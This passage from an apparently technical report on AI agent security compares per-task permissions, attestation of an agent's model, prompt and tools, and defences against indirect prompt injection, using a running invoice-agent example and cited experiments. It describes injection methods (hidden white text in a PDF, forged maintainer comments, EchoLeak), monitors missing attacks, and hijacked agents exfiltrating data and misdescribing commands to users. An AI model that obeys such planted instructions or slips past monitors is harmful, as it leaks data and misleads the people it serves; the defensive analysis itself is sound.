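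Narrowing each sub-agent's scope also doesn't track what the sub-agents spend in total. Suppose the invoice agent asks one sub-agent to pay the 4,900 euros, gets no reply, and asks another. Both have the same narrow scope, and both pay. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) observes that two sub-agents can each hold a valid scope when only one of them may spend what remains. To prevent the double payment, some system has to keep a shared balance.

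*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to estimate what narrowing could achieve. If each hand-over has a probability ε of requesting too wide a scope, the chance of at least one such request in *k* hand-overs is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 8%, this is 22.1% for three hand-overs and 48.7% for eight. If a narrowing check catches 95% of these requests, the chance that at least one gets past it in eight hand-overs is 3.16%. The model assumes that the errors are independent, which would be false if one attacker controlled the text entering the chain.

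The same calculation includes goal drift, where an agent reinterprets the task without asking for more authority. Goal drift reaches 34% after eight hand-overs, and narrowing doesn't reduce it.

### The case for narrow, short-lived permissions

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. In the strictest version for agents, an agent receives a credential for one task and loses it when the task ends. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls this just-in-time provisioning, and uses "zero standing privilege" for the state in which an agent holds no credential between tasks. Some people hope this would remove the need to examine an agent's behaviour.

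The main attraction is that the limit doesn't depend on the agent. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however sophisticated the agent's reasoning, and predicts that this will remain true as agents become more capable. If the invoice agent's token covers only today's three payments, it can lose at most 7,400 euros instead of a million, whether it is mistaken, deceived or pursuing its own aims.

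In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested the idea on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each read material containing a malicious instruction and chose a next action. The testbed then submitted that action under four kinds of authorisation, restoring the starting conditions each time. With a broad token, the service carried out a harmful action in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. With each of the three kinds of task-specific authorisation, the figure was zero.

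Hagverdiyev counts an action as harmful only if it falls outside the task's scope, so a service that enforces the scope correctly scores zero by definition. The experiment does show that the models chose an out-of-scope action in about a third of their valid decisions. The narrow scopes changed none of those choices, so the service had to block them. These rates may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger. Hagverdiyev also wrote the scope for each task by hand, but a firm would need a way to produce a new one every day.

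### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

This is awkward for the invoice agent because the suppliers and amounts are in mail it has not yet read. If it reads the mail first and then requests a matching token, whoever wrote the invoices has partly determined the token's scope. NIST is planning a project on agent identity and has asked for advice on the general problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable".

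Wei and Xiong add that the access an agent needs depends on which plan it chooses. It could draft a report from approved records on the firm's own machines, or send the same records to an outside analysis service. A scope that allows only what the outside service requires is still excessive, since the agent could have done the work without disclosing anything.

A firm could use another language model to set the permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that frontier models both withhold access that a task needs and grant access that it doesn't. It also reports that a classifier Anthropic uses to reduce permission prompts missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. Clearer instructions should reduce such errors, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports better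 decisions when the checking model has an explicit statement of what the user authorised.

Sharma and colleagues offer a more thorough reply with PAuth, a system that derives the permission from the task without relying on the agent. Every service involved receives the user's instruction and uses its own language model to translate it into the exact call it should expect, with formulas in place of values not yet known. Services sign the values they return, along with a record of how they produced them.

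Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Under PAuth, if Citi signs a statement that the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi but asks the user before paying $101. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

For the invoice agent, the ledger could sign the amount of each order so that the payment service could reject an invoice that a forger had inflated. The service would still accept the duplicate, because the standing instruction covers it. PAuth assumes that users state their tasks unambiguously and review them carefully, and that every service can run a language model that translates those tasks correctly. The design is promising for short, precise tasks, but an instruction like "handle the supplier invoices" leaves much more to interpretation.

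### Wide scopes for convenience

Firms often know how to narrow permissions but don't. They have traditionally given permissions to roles, such as "accounts clerk", because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. Some agent software makes broad access the default. Otsuka and colleagues observe that once an agent authenticates to a Model Context Protocol server, it can use every tool on it without a separate check for each. A firm that put its ledger and payment tools on one server would give both to an agent that only needed to look up an order.

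Agents don't reliably choose the option with fewer privileges on their own. *FORTIS* (2026) gives a model a task and a list of skills with different privileges, without telling it to prefer the least powerful. It tests ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* describes the result as substantial over-privilege.

Better tools could answer much of this practical objection. An agent's task already arrives as text, so software can calculate a set of permissions when someone assigns the work, which was never practical for human employees. And if a token expires every evening, nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

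### Harm within the narrowest useful scope

However narrow the firm makes the agent's scope, it will still include some harmful actions, because they use the same permissions as useful ones. An agent that can pay a supplier 4,900 euros when the firm owes that sum can usually pay it when the firm doesn't. An agent that can send suppliers confirmations can send one with a false delivery date. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of individually authorised steps may also produce an outcome that no single decision approved, as when the agent reads the ledger for one purpose and writes to a supplier for another.

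Defenders of narrow permissions promise only to limit the damage from errors. That is a good reason to adopt per-task credentials, since losing 4,900 euros is much better than losing a million. But even on their view, someone still has to check whether the agent is doing the right thing with those credentials.

It also works better for money than for information. A bank may be able to recover a payment, but revoking an agent's access doesn't recall what it has already disclosed, as Wei and Xiong note. One email containing the firm's prices could cost more than the day's three invoices combined.

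Services can also protect the action itself. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends spending caps, a receipt, a way to undo the action, and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible. If the bank held each payment for a day, the head of accounts might notice that the firm was paying the same 4,900 euros twice. Confirmation works only if people read what they are approving, but Sharma and colleagues warn that users who get many such requests tend to turn on automatic approval.

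## Configuration attestation: showing which model, instructions and tools are running

Configuration attestation is signed evidence of what is running, and it is meant to reveal changes to an agent's model, instructions or tools. The bank in the invoice example can establish who is calling and what the caller may do, but those checks would not reveal that an engineer had deleted the line in the system prompt about matching invoices to orders, or that someone had moved the agent to a cheaper model.

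Attestation provides evidence about the copy of a program that is running. Authentication checks only the caller's key, and in code signing, a publisher signs a program before releasing it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that code signing ties a file to its publisher but doesn't guarantee that later outputs come from the intended program. A server could store a correctly signed copy of the invoice agent's software and run something else. Evidence about the running copy has to come from the machine that runs it, and most of the difficulties with attestation follow from this.

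### Roles and steps

RFC 9334, the IETF's standard vocabulary for attestation, names three main roles. The Attester is the system whose configuration is in question, the Verifier examines the evidence, and the Relying Party uses the result to make a decision. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the Relying Party may also act as the Verifier. For the invoice agent, the Attester is the machine that runs it and the Relying Party is the bank, which can examine the evidence itself or pay a specialist service to do so.

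The firm also has to supply reference values, which are the hashes of the configuration it has approved. The procedure then goes like this:

1. The machine measures the agent's parts as it loads them, which means that it computes a hash of each one.
2. The bank sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The machine signs a report containing the hashes and the nonce.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with the reference values.
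5. The bank accepts the agent's request if everything matches and refuses it otherwise.

The nonce prevents the machine from replaying a report it signed before someone changed the prompt. The report should also include the public key that protects the current connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the nonce and the key together tie the report to the connection in use. Otherwise a dishonest machine could obtain a genuine report from an honest one and present it as its own.

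If ordinary software signs the report, whoever controls the machine can make it sign anything. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to prevent this. It is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that even the operating system can't read or modify. The hardware measures the code loaded into this area and signs the report with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. Two current TEEs, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, can protect an entire virtual machine and encrypt its memory. With a TEE, the bank has to trust the manufacturer but, in theory, not the firm's administrators or its cloud provider.

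### How an edited prompt changes the hash

Suppose the invoice agent's approved system prompt contains the sentence "Match every invoice to an order before paying." The firm runs the whole prompt through SHA-256, a standard function that produces a 256-bit hash, and stores the result, which begins with 4c1f, as a reference value.

An engineer then deletes the sentence. The machine hashes the new prompt when it restarts the agent, and the hash now begins with, say, 9a07. The chance that two given texts share a SHA-256 hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so the bank can be confident that the prompt has changed. If the report lists a separate hash for each part, the bank can also see that the model and tools are still the approved ones.

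Correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash as completely as deleting a safeguard, so the hash doesn't show how much an edit matters, and the firm has to approve a new reference value after every edit. If the engineer who deletes the sentence can also approve reference values, they can register the new hash and the report will match. The firm could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each new value.

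### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (November 2026), Nguyen and Husain tested how much attestation adds to other checks. The paper describes a simulated federation of eight organisations that hold student records, each with five agents covering admissions, financial aid, the registrar, advising and contact with other organisations. The attack tests used two of the eight organisations.

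They devised 14 attacks and tried five wordings of each on five models, three times, for a total of 75 trials per attack. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Five judge models read each trial and decided by majority vote whether the attack had failed. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, but four of them were also models being tested, so some graded their own transcripts.

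Nguyen and Husain began with no checks and added four layers in turn:

- The identity layer requires a request signed with the agent's key.
- The certificate layer requires a valid certificate from a recognised authority.
- The attestation layer compares the running model, one tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions.
- The policy layer applies three fixed rules to database reads and writes.

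The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed. Each column includes the layers to its left. A dash marks a value that Nguyen and Husain inferred from how the checks work, without running the trials.

| Attack | No checks | + identity | + certificates | + attestation | + policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
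| Agent told to extract another office's data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Insider exporting records in bulk | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Resubmitted transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Instructions hidden in notes | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Swapped model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapped tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Change of records ordered by another organisation | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
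| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | – | 100 | – | – |
| Certificate from the wrong authority | 75 | – | 100 | – | – |
| Edited system prompt | 27 | – | – | 100 | – |
| All attacks, including inferred values | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Attestation stopped every swapped model, swapped tool and edited prompt. Before attestation was added, nothing had stopped the swapped model, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job with no sign that anything was wrong. This one attack accounts for about half of the overall rise from 61% to 76%, since going from 0% to 100% on one of 14 attacks adds about 7 points. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose to include.

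The rate for hidden instructions stayed near 52% whatever they added. The malicious instruction was in a student's advising notes, which the attestation layer doesn't examine. Any resistance came from the models themselves. Two never resisted, while another resisted in 93% of trials. Newer models would probably do better, but not because of attestation.

The checks had very little effect on speed or task completion. Checking a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, and the agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with the full system and 91% without it.

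Some of the smaller differences in the table are noise. Even results for attacks that no layer addresses differed by 10 to 25 points between columns, and three of the five models returned some empty replies in the early runs. The perfect scores are more reliable because ordinary code made those decisions.

But perfect scores were to be expected from this design. The simulation ran in a single process, and the attestation layer compared values in that process without a signed report or a TEE. The experiment shows that the comparison catches a change when the measurement is accurate, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could falsify the measurement. The software also identified tools only by module and function name, so someone who rewrote the code inside a function but kept both names would presumably pass the check.

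Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that lets one organisation check another's agent. The firm's certificate authority writes the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, which the bank can compare with the token. Nguyen and Husain found no such feature in the other open-source tools they examined. However, the attack results come from the simulation, not this package. The agent's own host also generates the reports, so a compromised host could report the approved hashes while running something else.

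### Evidence that doesn't depend on the host

Three other designs try to produce evidence that the bank could believe even if it distrusted whoever runs the agent's server.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which runs many agents inside one TEE-protected virtual machine and connects it to a similarly protected graphics processor. Omega's reports cover more than the three items in Nguyen and Husain's simulation. They include the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model), the policy on what the agent may do, the user's input and the final result.

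Measuring all of this for every task would be slow. In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega therefore measures the rarely changing parts once and reuses the results. For each new task, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. It combines these measurements with the stored ones and a fresh nonce from the user.

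Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that, under the protocol, if a report passes verification, a genuine copy of Omega in the stated configuration computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. Their prototype lacks the hardware privilege levels that the design calls for to isolate agents from the software supervising them.

Omega suits a firm that runs its own model. If the firm instead rents the invoice agent from a software company, the company may refuse to disclose its system prompt, and then the bank has no reference value to compare. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, offer a way to prove something narrower. A guardrail is software that screens an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks those it judges unsafe. The company puts a public guardrail inside a TEE and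 then loads its private agent, so that everything the agent receives or sends passes through the guardrail. The signed report contains a measurement *m* of the guardrail program and a value

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the user's input and *r* is the response. Anyone can compute the expected *m* from the public code, and *d* from the messages they sent and received. If both match and the signature is valid, the published guardrail handled this exact exchange. The agent's prompt stays secret.

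Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation report 100 times and the response 100 times, and every altered version failed verification. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Creating a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. The server cost 19 cents an hour, roughly 18 times as much as the smallest suitable ordinary server.

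They warn against reading the proof as a "proof-of-safety". Guardrails make mistakes, and the content filter in their tests caught only 54% of unsafe messages. A dishonest company also has the guardrail's code, so it can look for inputs that fool the guardrail and then present a valid proof alongside a harmful response. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice this way. They suggest that users demand proof of a guardrail that researchers have tested widely. This would help with weak guardrails, but less with a company determined to get around a good one.

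Grigor and colleagues propose the third design, VET, for agents assembled from services that different companies run. An Agent Identity Document lists the model and each tool, with a method of verifying each. The document's hash is the agent's identifier, so replacing the model produces a different agent. One component might use TEE attestation and another a cryptographic proof. Grigor and colleagues show that the combined proof is sound as long as the proof for each component is. The combined proof can resist only attackers that every component proof can resist.

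### Models reached through a company's API

Many firms use a model through a model company's API, its interface for other programs, instead of running one themselves. If the invoice agent works this way, its server has no model weights to hash. The server can report which model it requested, but it can't confirm that this model produced the answer.

VET addresses part of this problem with Web Proofs. The agent's server and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the model company, so that neither can complete it alone and the notary never sees the content. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange, which proves that the response came from the model company's server and that the agent's host didn't alter it. The first message in a conversation took 15% to 80% longer than a direct request, and by the 32nd message the slowdown was about two to eight times. That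 may be tolerable for an agent that pays a few invoices an hour.

Grigor and colleagues assume that the company running the API is honest. A Web Proof would not show that the company had answered with a cheaper model than the one it advertised.

Some unofficial resellers appear to make such substitutions. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that sell unofficial access to well-known models, and 187 research papers whose code used them. They tested 24 model endpoints from three of the services with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions, and 11 failed. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a fingerprint match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that passing once doesn't show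 which model will handle later requests. They don't extend the result to the other 14 services.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by replacing only some of the answers. *API-TAIL*, by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), is a statistical test for this. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to score how surprising each response is. For a response of *L* tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), let *s*ₜ be the surprisal of token *t*, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gave it. Let *H*ₜ be the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² its variance. The score is

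*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Responses from the advertised model should mostly score near zero, and a score above 3 should be rare. But honest providers use different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the responses still above 3. The auditor flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold, which was between five and eight out of 200 responses in the main tests.

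The test used 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, and wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. When a provider replaced a tenth of its answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed an earlier test for the same problem, but in Mei and colleagues' comparison it never reached that detection rate once they calibrated it to allow for honest differences in settings.

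The new test largely missed one close substitute, the previous release of the same model served from its developer's own platform. It flagged at most 7% of audits with long responses, even when the provider replaced a quarter of its answers. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't apply the test to closed models such as Claude or GPT. A firm that uses a closed model can compare a reseller with the official API, but it has to trust the official API.

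The firm may also connect through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model companies. Xie and colleagues explain that a router can read and rewrite everything that passes through it, including tool calls. It could change the supplier in the model's payment call without the agent or the model company noticing. Their system, AEGIS, moves the part of the router that handles the text into a TEE, and the agent's software checks the measurement before sending anything. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack they tried and added about six milliseconds per request. It also assumes an honest model company, so it protects the answer in transit but doesn't establish which model wrote it.

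### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

Even when the firm runs everything in a TEE, the evidence is reliable only if the key that signs it stays secret. In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks on TEEs, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Sakurai explains that both use an interposer, which fits between a server's memory modules and their sockets. Current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and uses these repetitions to recover secrets. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses refer to one physical location.

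According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, and the researchers extracted signing keys even from some fully updated machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the researchers forged an Intel report that passed at Intel's highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements. Someone with such a key could sign a report containing the invoice agent's approved hashes while running a different agent on an unprotected computer.

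AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for this because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is designed to resist. The forum post attributes the same position to Intel. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, defends the position, arguing that the design always relied on the hardware's host not to tamper with it.

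Installing an interposer requires physical access, so one defence is to establish who has that access. Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique number. The Verifier checks that the number in the attestation report matches the one in the certificate. An attacker who has extracted a key from their own server will fail this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different processor. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are similar, and AMD has a type of signing key, VLEK, that ties a report to a particular cloud provider.

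This reply removes part of the appeal of TEEs, because the bank now has to trust the organisation that guards the building. That trust may well be justified for a large cloud provider's data centre, but probably not for a small software company's server room.

Physical security also doesn't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive the keys that sign their attestation reports. The result concerns one older generation of processors.

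These attacks matter most when the agent's host is the adversary. A firm that mainly worries about careless edits or remote intruders changing a prompt file can still use attestation to catch these changes, because few of the people making them will be able to extract a signing key.

### Memory and retrieved content

A reference value works only for something the firm can approve in advance. That includes the invoice agent's model and system prompt, but not its incoming mail, the ledger entries it looks up or the notes it saves between sessions. These inputs change every day, and they can influence a payment as much as the system prompt can.

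For example, an invoice might contain an instruction for the agent to remember that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent saves a note and a week later pays the wrong account, even though its model, prompt and tools still match the approved hashes.

Omega protects stored memory against tampering. It encrypts each entry and numbers it with a counter, so a cloud operator can't alter an entry or restore an older version without detection. But Omega would also preserve the false note about the bank account, because the agent saved that note itself.

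Something similar applies to retrieved documents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity (the stated program really produced the output) from data integrity (the program really fetched its data from the stated source). Neither establishes that the data are true. In the paper's example, trusted hardware can prove which website a weather report came from, but not whether it is raining. For the invoice agent, it could prove that an email came from the supplier's mail server, which is useful against forgers but not against a dishonest supplier or someone who has broken into the supplier's account.

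If a report includes hashes of the agent's inputs, as Omega's do, the firm can confirm after a bad payment which email the agent had read, as long as it has kept a copy. Before the payment, there is no approved email to compare with the one the agent read.

### The time between check and action

An attestation report describes the agent's configuration at one moment, and the configuration can change before the agent acts. Suppose the firm attests the invoice agent every hour and the agent makes one payment a minute. If someone changes the prompt at a random moment, the agent will make 30 payments on average, and at most 60, before the next check.

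The gap can also occur when one agent passes work to another. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the attestation check ran once, when a request entered the federation. If the first agent passed the work to a second one, nobody checked the second agent's configuration.

The best reply is to attest each action. Jin and colleagues' system can produce a report for every response, and each report takes around a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for payments. The bank could require a report that includes a hash of the payment instruction, so that the evidence would apply only to that payment. VET also ties its proofs to individual outputs, but Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet guarantee freshness. A dishonest host could present an old proof again, or generate several genuine outputs and submit only the one it preferred. A nonce from the bank would prevent the reuse of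 old proofs but not this selection of outputs.

A fresh report may also contain an old measurement, because TEEs generally measure a program when it loads, and later changes in memory don't affect the hash. Jin and colleagues note that in their design the private agent loads after the measurement. If the guardrail program had a flaw that let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could switch off the guardrail without changing the hash. They suggest restricting the agent to prompts that contain no executable code. That would remove the most obvious route, but the guardrail program would still have to be free of such flaws.

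### Which code runs and how it behaves

If the firm solves all of these problems and the bank receives an unforgeable report for every payment, the bank knows exactly which configuration is running. But according to the primer on SEV-SNP, attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". Xie and colleagues add that a measurement identifies good code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild it to get the same hash.

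This is hard but possible for ordinary software. The part of AEGIS that handles the text is 851 lines long, and a competent programmer can read it. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them what the model will do with every invoice, so the firm has to rely on testing.

Attestation makes those tests more useful by showing whether their results still apply. If the firm tests the agent on 10,000 old invoices and records the hashes of its configuration, a matching report in November shows that the results apply to the agent now running. A mismatch would reveal that the supplier had quietly changed the model after passing an audit, a problem that Agent Name Service leaves to future work. The test results still only estimate how the agent will handle similar invoices. If 3 of the 10,000 led to a double payment, then even with every report valid, the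 attested agent will presumably keep making that mistake at about the same rate.

An attacker can also write an invoice unlike any in the test. The invoice with the hidden white text changes none of the hashes, so the attestation report would still be valid while the agent was mailing out the ledger.

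## Indirect prompt injection: taking over an agent whose identity stays valid

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no password or access to the agent's machine. Anyone who knows the invoice agent's email address can try it.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Conventional software keeps instructions and data apart. When a payroll program reads an employee's name from a file, it stores the name as a value, and the name can't add a step to the program. This separation sometimes fails. In SQL injection, an old attack, someone types punctuation into a form so that a database treats part of a name as a command. The standard remedy is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database interprets the command before it adds the data.

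A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, because both share its context window. Markers show where each part begins, but the model calculates its next words from the whole sequence. Developers train models to follow the system prompt and the user and to treat tool results as data, but this is a learned tendency that no software enforces.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, trace the problem to this missing boundary and describe it formally. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* the data it can trust, such as a sender's address recorded by the mail system, and *U* the data that outsiders can write, such as the body of an email. The attacker adds text *A* to *U*. In slightly simplified notation, an injected instruction succeeds when

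LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

The agent then does almost exactly what it would have done if the attacker had been able to write in its instructions.

The model can't ignore what it reads, because the invoice has to determine whom the agent pays and how much. Honest invoices also contain requests, for example to quote a reference number or to send the payment advice to a particular address. The agent can't tell from the wording of a request whether it should comply, because that depends on what the firm wants.

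### Related attacks

Several other attacks have similar results, but the attacker has to reach something different in each, so different checks can reveal them.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Check that can reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions in an invoice that the agent will read | None that looks only at keys, scopes or configuration |
| Direct prompt injection | Gives the agent instructions as its user, to override its rules | Authentication identifies the user but doesn't reveal the attack |
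| Edited system prompt | Changes the agent's standing instructions on the firm's server | Comparison of the configuration hash with the approved one |
| Poisoned tool description | Hides instructions in the text that tells the model what a tool does | The same comparison, if it covers descriptions and the firm approved a clean one |
| Stolen credential | Copies the agent's token and uses it from another machine | A sender-constrained token, which fails without the agent's private key |

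Tool description poisoning is the attack most similar to indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious tool server that hides instructions in its descriptions to extract data, and that an agent can't distinguish from a legitimate server. If the firm approved a description that was already poisoned, its hash would match the approved hash every time.

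A model that resists malicious documents won't necessarily resist malicious users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the developer's tests of the new model, reports that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it refused malicious requests from users least often of the models compared. The card also reports that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some settings.

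### The invoice agent reads a PDF

At 10:02 an email arrives from an approved supplier's address with a PDF invoice for 1,600 euros. Someone has added a paragraph in white text on the white page, so a person who opened the file would see an ordinary invoice. The text-extraction software discards the colours, so the model receives the hidden paragraph in the same form as the rest of the text. The paragraph contains a request to send the ledger to an outside email address.

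The agent reads the ledger, mails an extract to that address, then returns to the invoice. It finds the matching order, pays the 1,600 euros and sends the supplier a confirmation. Because the supplier is satisfied and the books balance, nobody at the firm has a reason to check the agent's outgoing mail.

Suppose the firm had run every check at 10:01 and again at 10:03:

- **Key:** The agent signs a fresh random number, and the signature matches the public key in the registry. The PDF had no effect on the private key.
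- **Token:** The authorisation server issued the token to this agent that morning. It has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.
- **Scope:** The token permits reading the ledger, sending mail and paying this supplier up to 5,000 euros. The agent did nothing else.
- **Configuration hash:** The hash of the system prompt still begins with 4c1f, and the model and tools match the approved versions.

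All four checks pass both times, even though a stranger received the firm's ledger between them.

### The argument that identity checks cannot detect injection

The example is an instance of a general argument:

1. The result of an identity check depends only on the agent's keys, tokens, scopes, configuration and registry status.
2. An injected instruction changes none of these.
3. Therefore, the check gives the same result before and after the agent reads the instruction.

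The conclusion follows from the premises. It also fits Nguyen and Husain's simulation, where resistance to hidden instructions stayed near 52% whichever identity checks they added. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model up to governance, and offers a more general version of the conclusion, a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. The theorem does not cover attacks that also leave traces at other layers. The second premise raises the question of whether real injections leave such traces.

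The first premise describes how firms usually build these checks, but they could build them differently. Under one proposal, a monitor would watch the agent's inputs and tool calls for signs of hijacking and, if it found any, signal the authorisation server to revoke the agent's tokens. The confidence layer in Otsuka and colleagues' definition of identity could work this way. They also describe a commercial product, HUMAN Security's AgenticTrust, that assesses an agent by the context of its request, such as where it came from and who delegated it, rather than by network signatures alone.

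With such a system, the check at 10:03 might fail, which would make the first premise false. The proposal is useful because one revocation can stop the agent at the bank, the mail server and the ledger together. But all the information about the hijacking comes from the monitor. If the monitor misses the attack, the token stays valid, and the bank may trust it more than before because it now appears to be evidence that the agent is behaving properly.

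Monitors miss attacks. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that scans incoming text for injected instructions, flagged 326 of 935 attacks (35%). Monitors can also react too late, since the invoice agent needed only one email to leak the ledger. A false alarm would stop the firm from paying any invoices, which gives it a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

The second premise also has exceptions, because an injected instruction could make an agent edit its own configuration if the agent has permission. For example, Otsuka and colleagues mention that OpenClaw agents keep their lasting values and goals in a file called SOUL.md. If the approved configuration included a hash of that file, an altered copy would fail the next comparison.

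An injected instruction could also call for something outside the agent's scope, such as a payment of 50,000 euros. The bank would refuse, and the refusal might prompt someone at the firm to investigate. Omega's reports include a hash of the agent's input, which would also change, but it changes with every legitimate PDF.

So the second premise holds for an attacker who stays within the agent's scope and doesn't change its configuration. The attacker in the example does both without giving anything up, because the agent's scope already includes what they want.

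Identity checks can still help if the firm applies them to the people who write to the agent. If the firm accepted only invoices digitally signed by a supplier, strangers could no longer send the agent a PDF. But the model also has to read the sender's identity correctly, and attackers have found ways to interfere with that.

### Documented flaws in real products

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's email and files. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal material and put some of that material into the web address of an image. The victim's browser then sent that material to the attacker by trying to load the image, without the victim clicking on anything.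 Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Throughout this attack, the assistant was the genuine Copilot and used permissions that its user had, so checking its identity or permissions would have found nothing wrong.

The agents in the 2026 cases can do more than answer questions. Choi and colleagues demonstrated attacks on three agents that use a web browser and three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three companies acknowledged the reports. As with EchoLeak, researchers found these flaws, so the cases show what an attacker could do but not how often criminals succeed.

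In one demonstration, a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error by following a discussion on GitHub. Because strangers can post there, the developer tells the agent to apply only the fix the project's maintainer recommends. The attacker posts a comment formatted so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment by the maintainer. The agent then runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

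All three coding agents asked for approval before running a command. This didn't help much, because the agent told the developer that the maintainer had recommended the fix. One of the browser agents, Claude in Chrome, also asked before clicking, but it didn't identify the button.

### False data instead of false instructions

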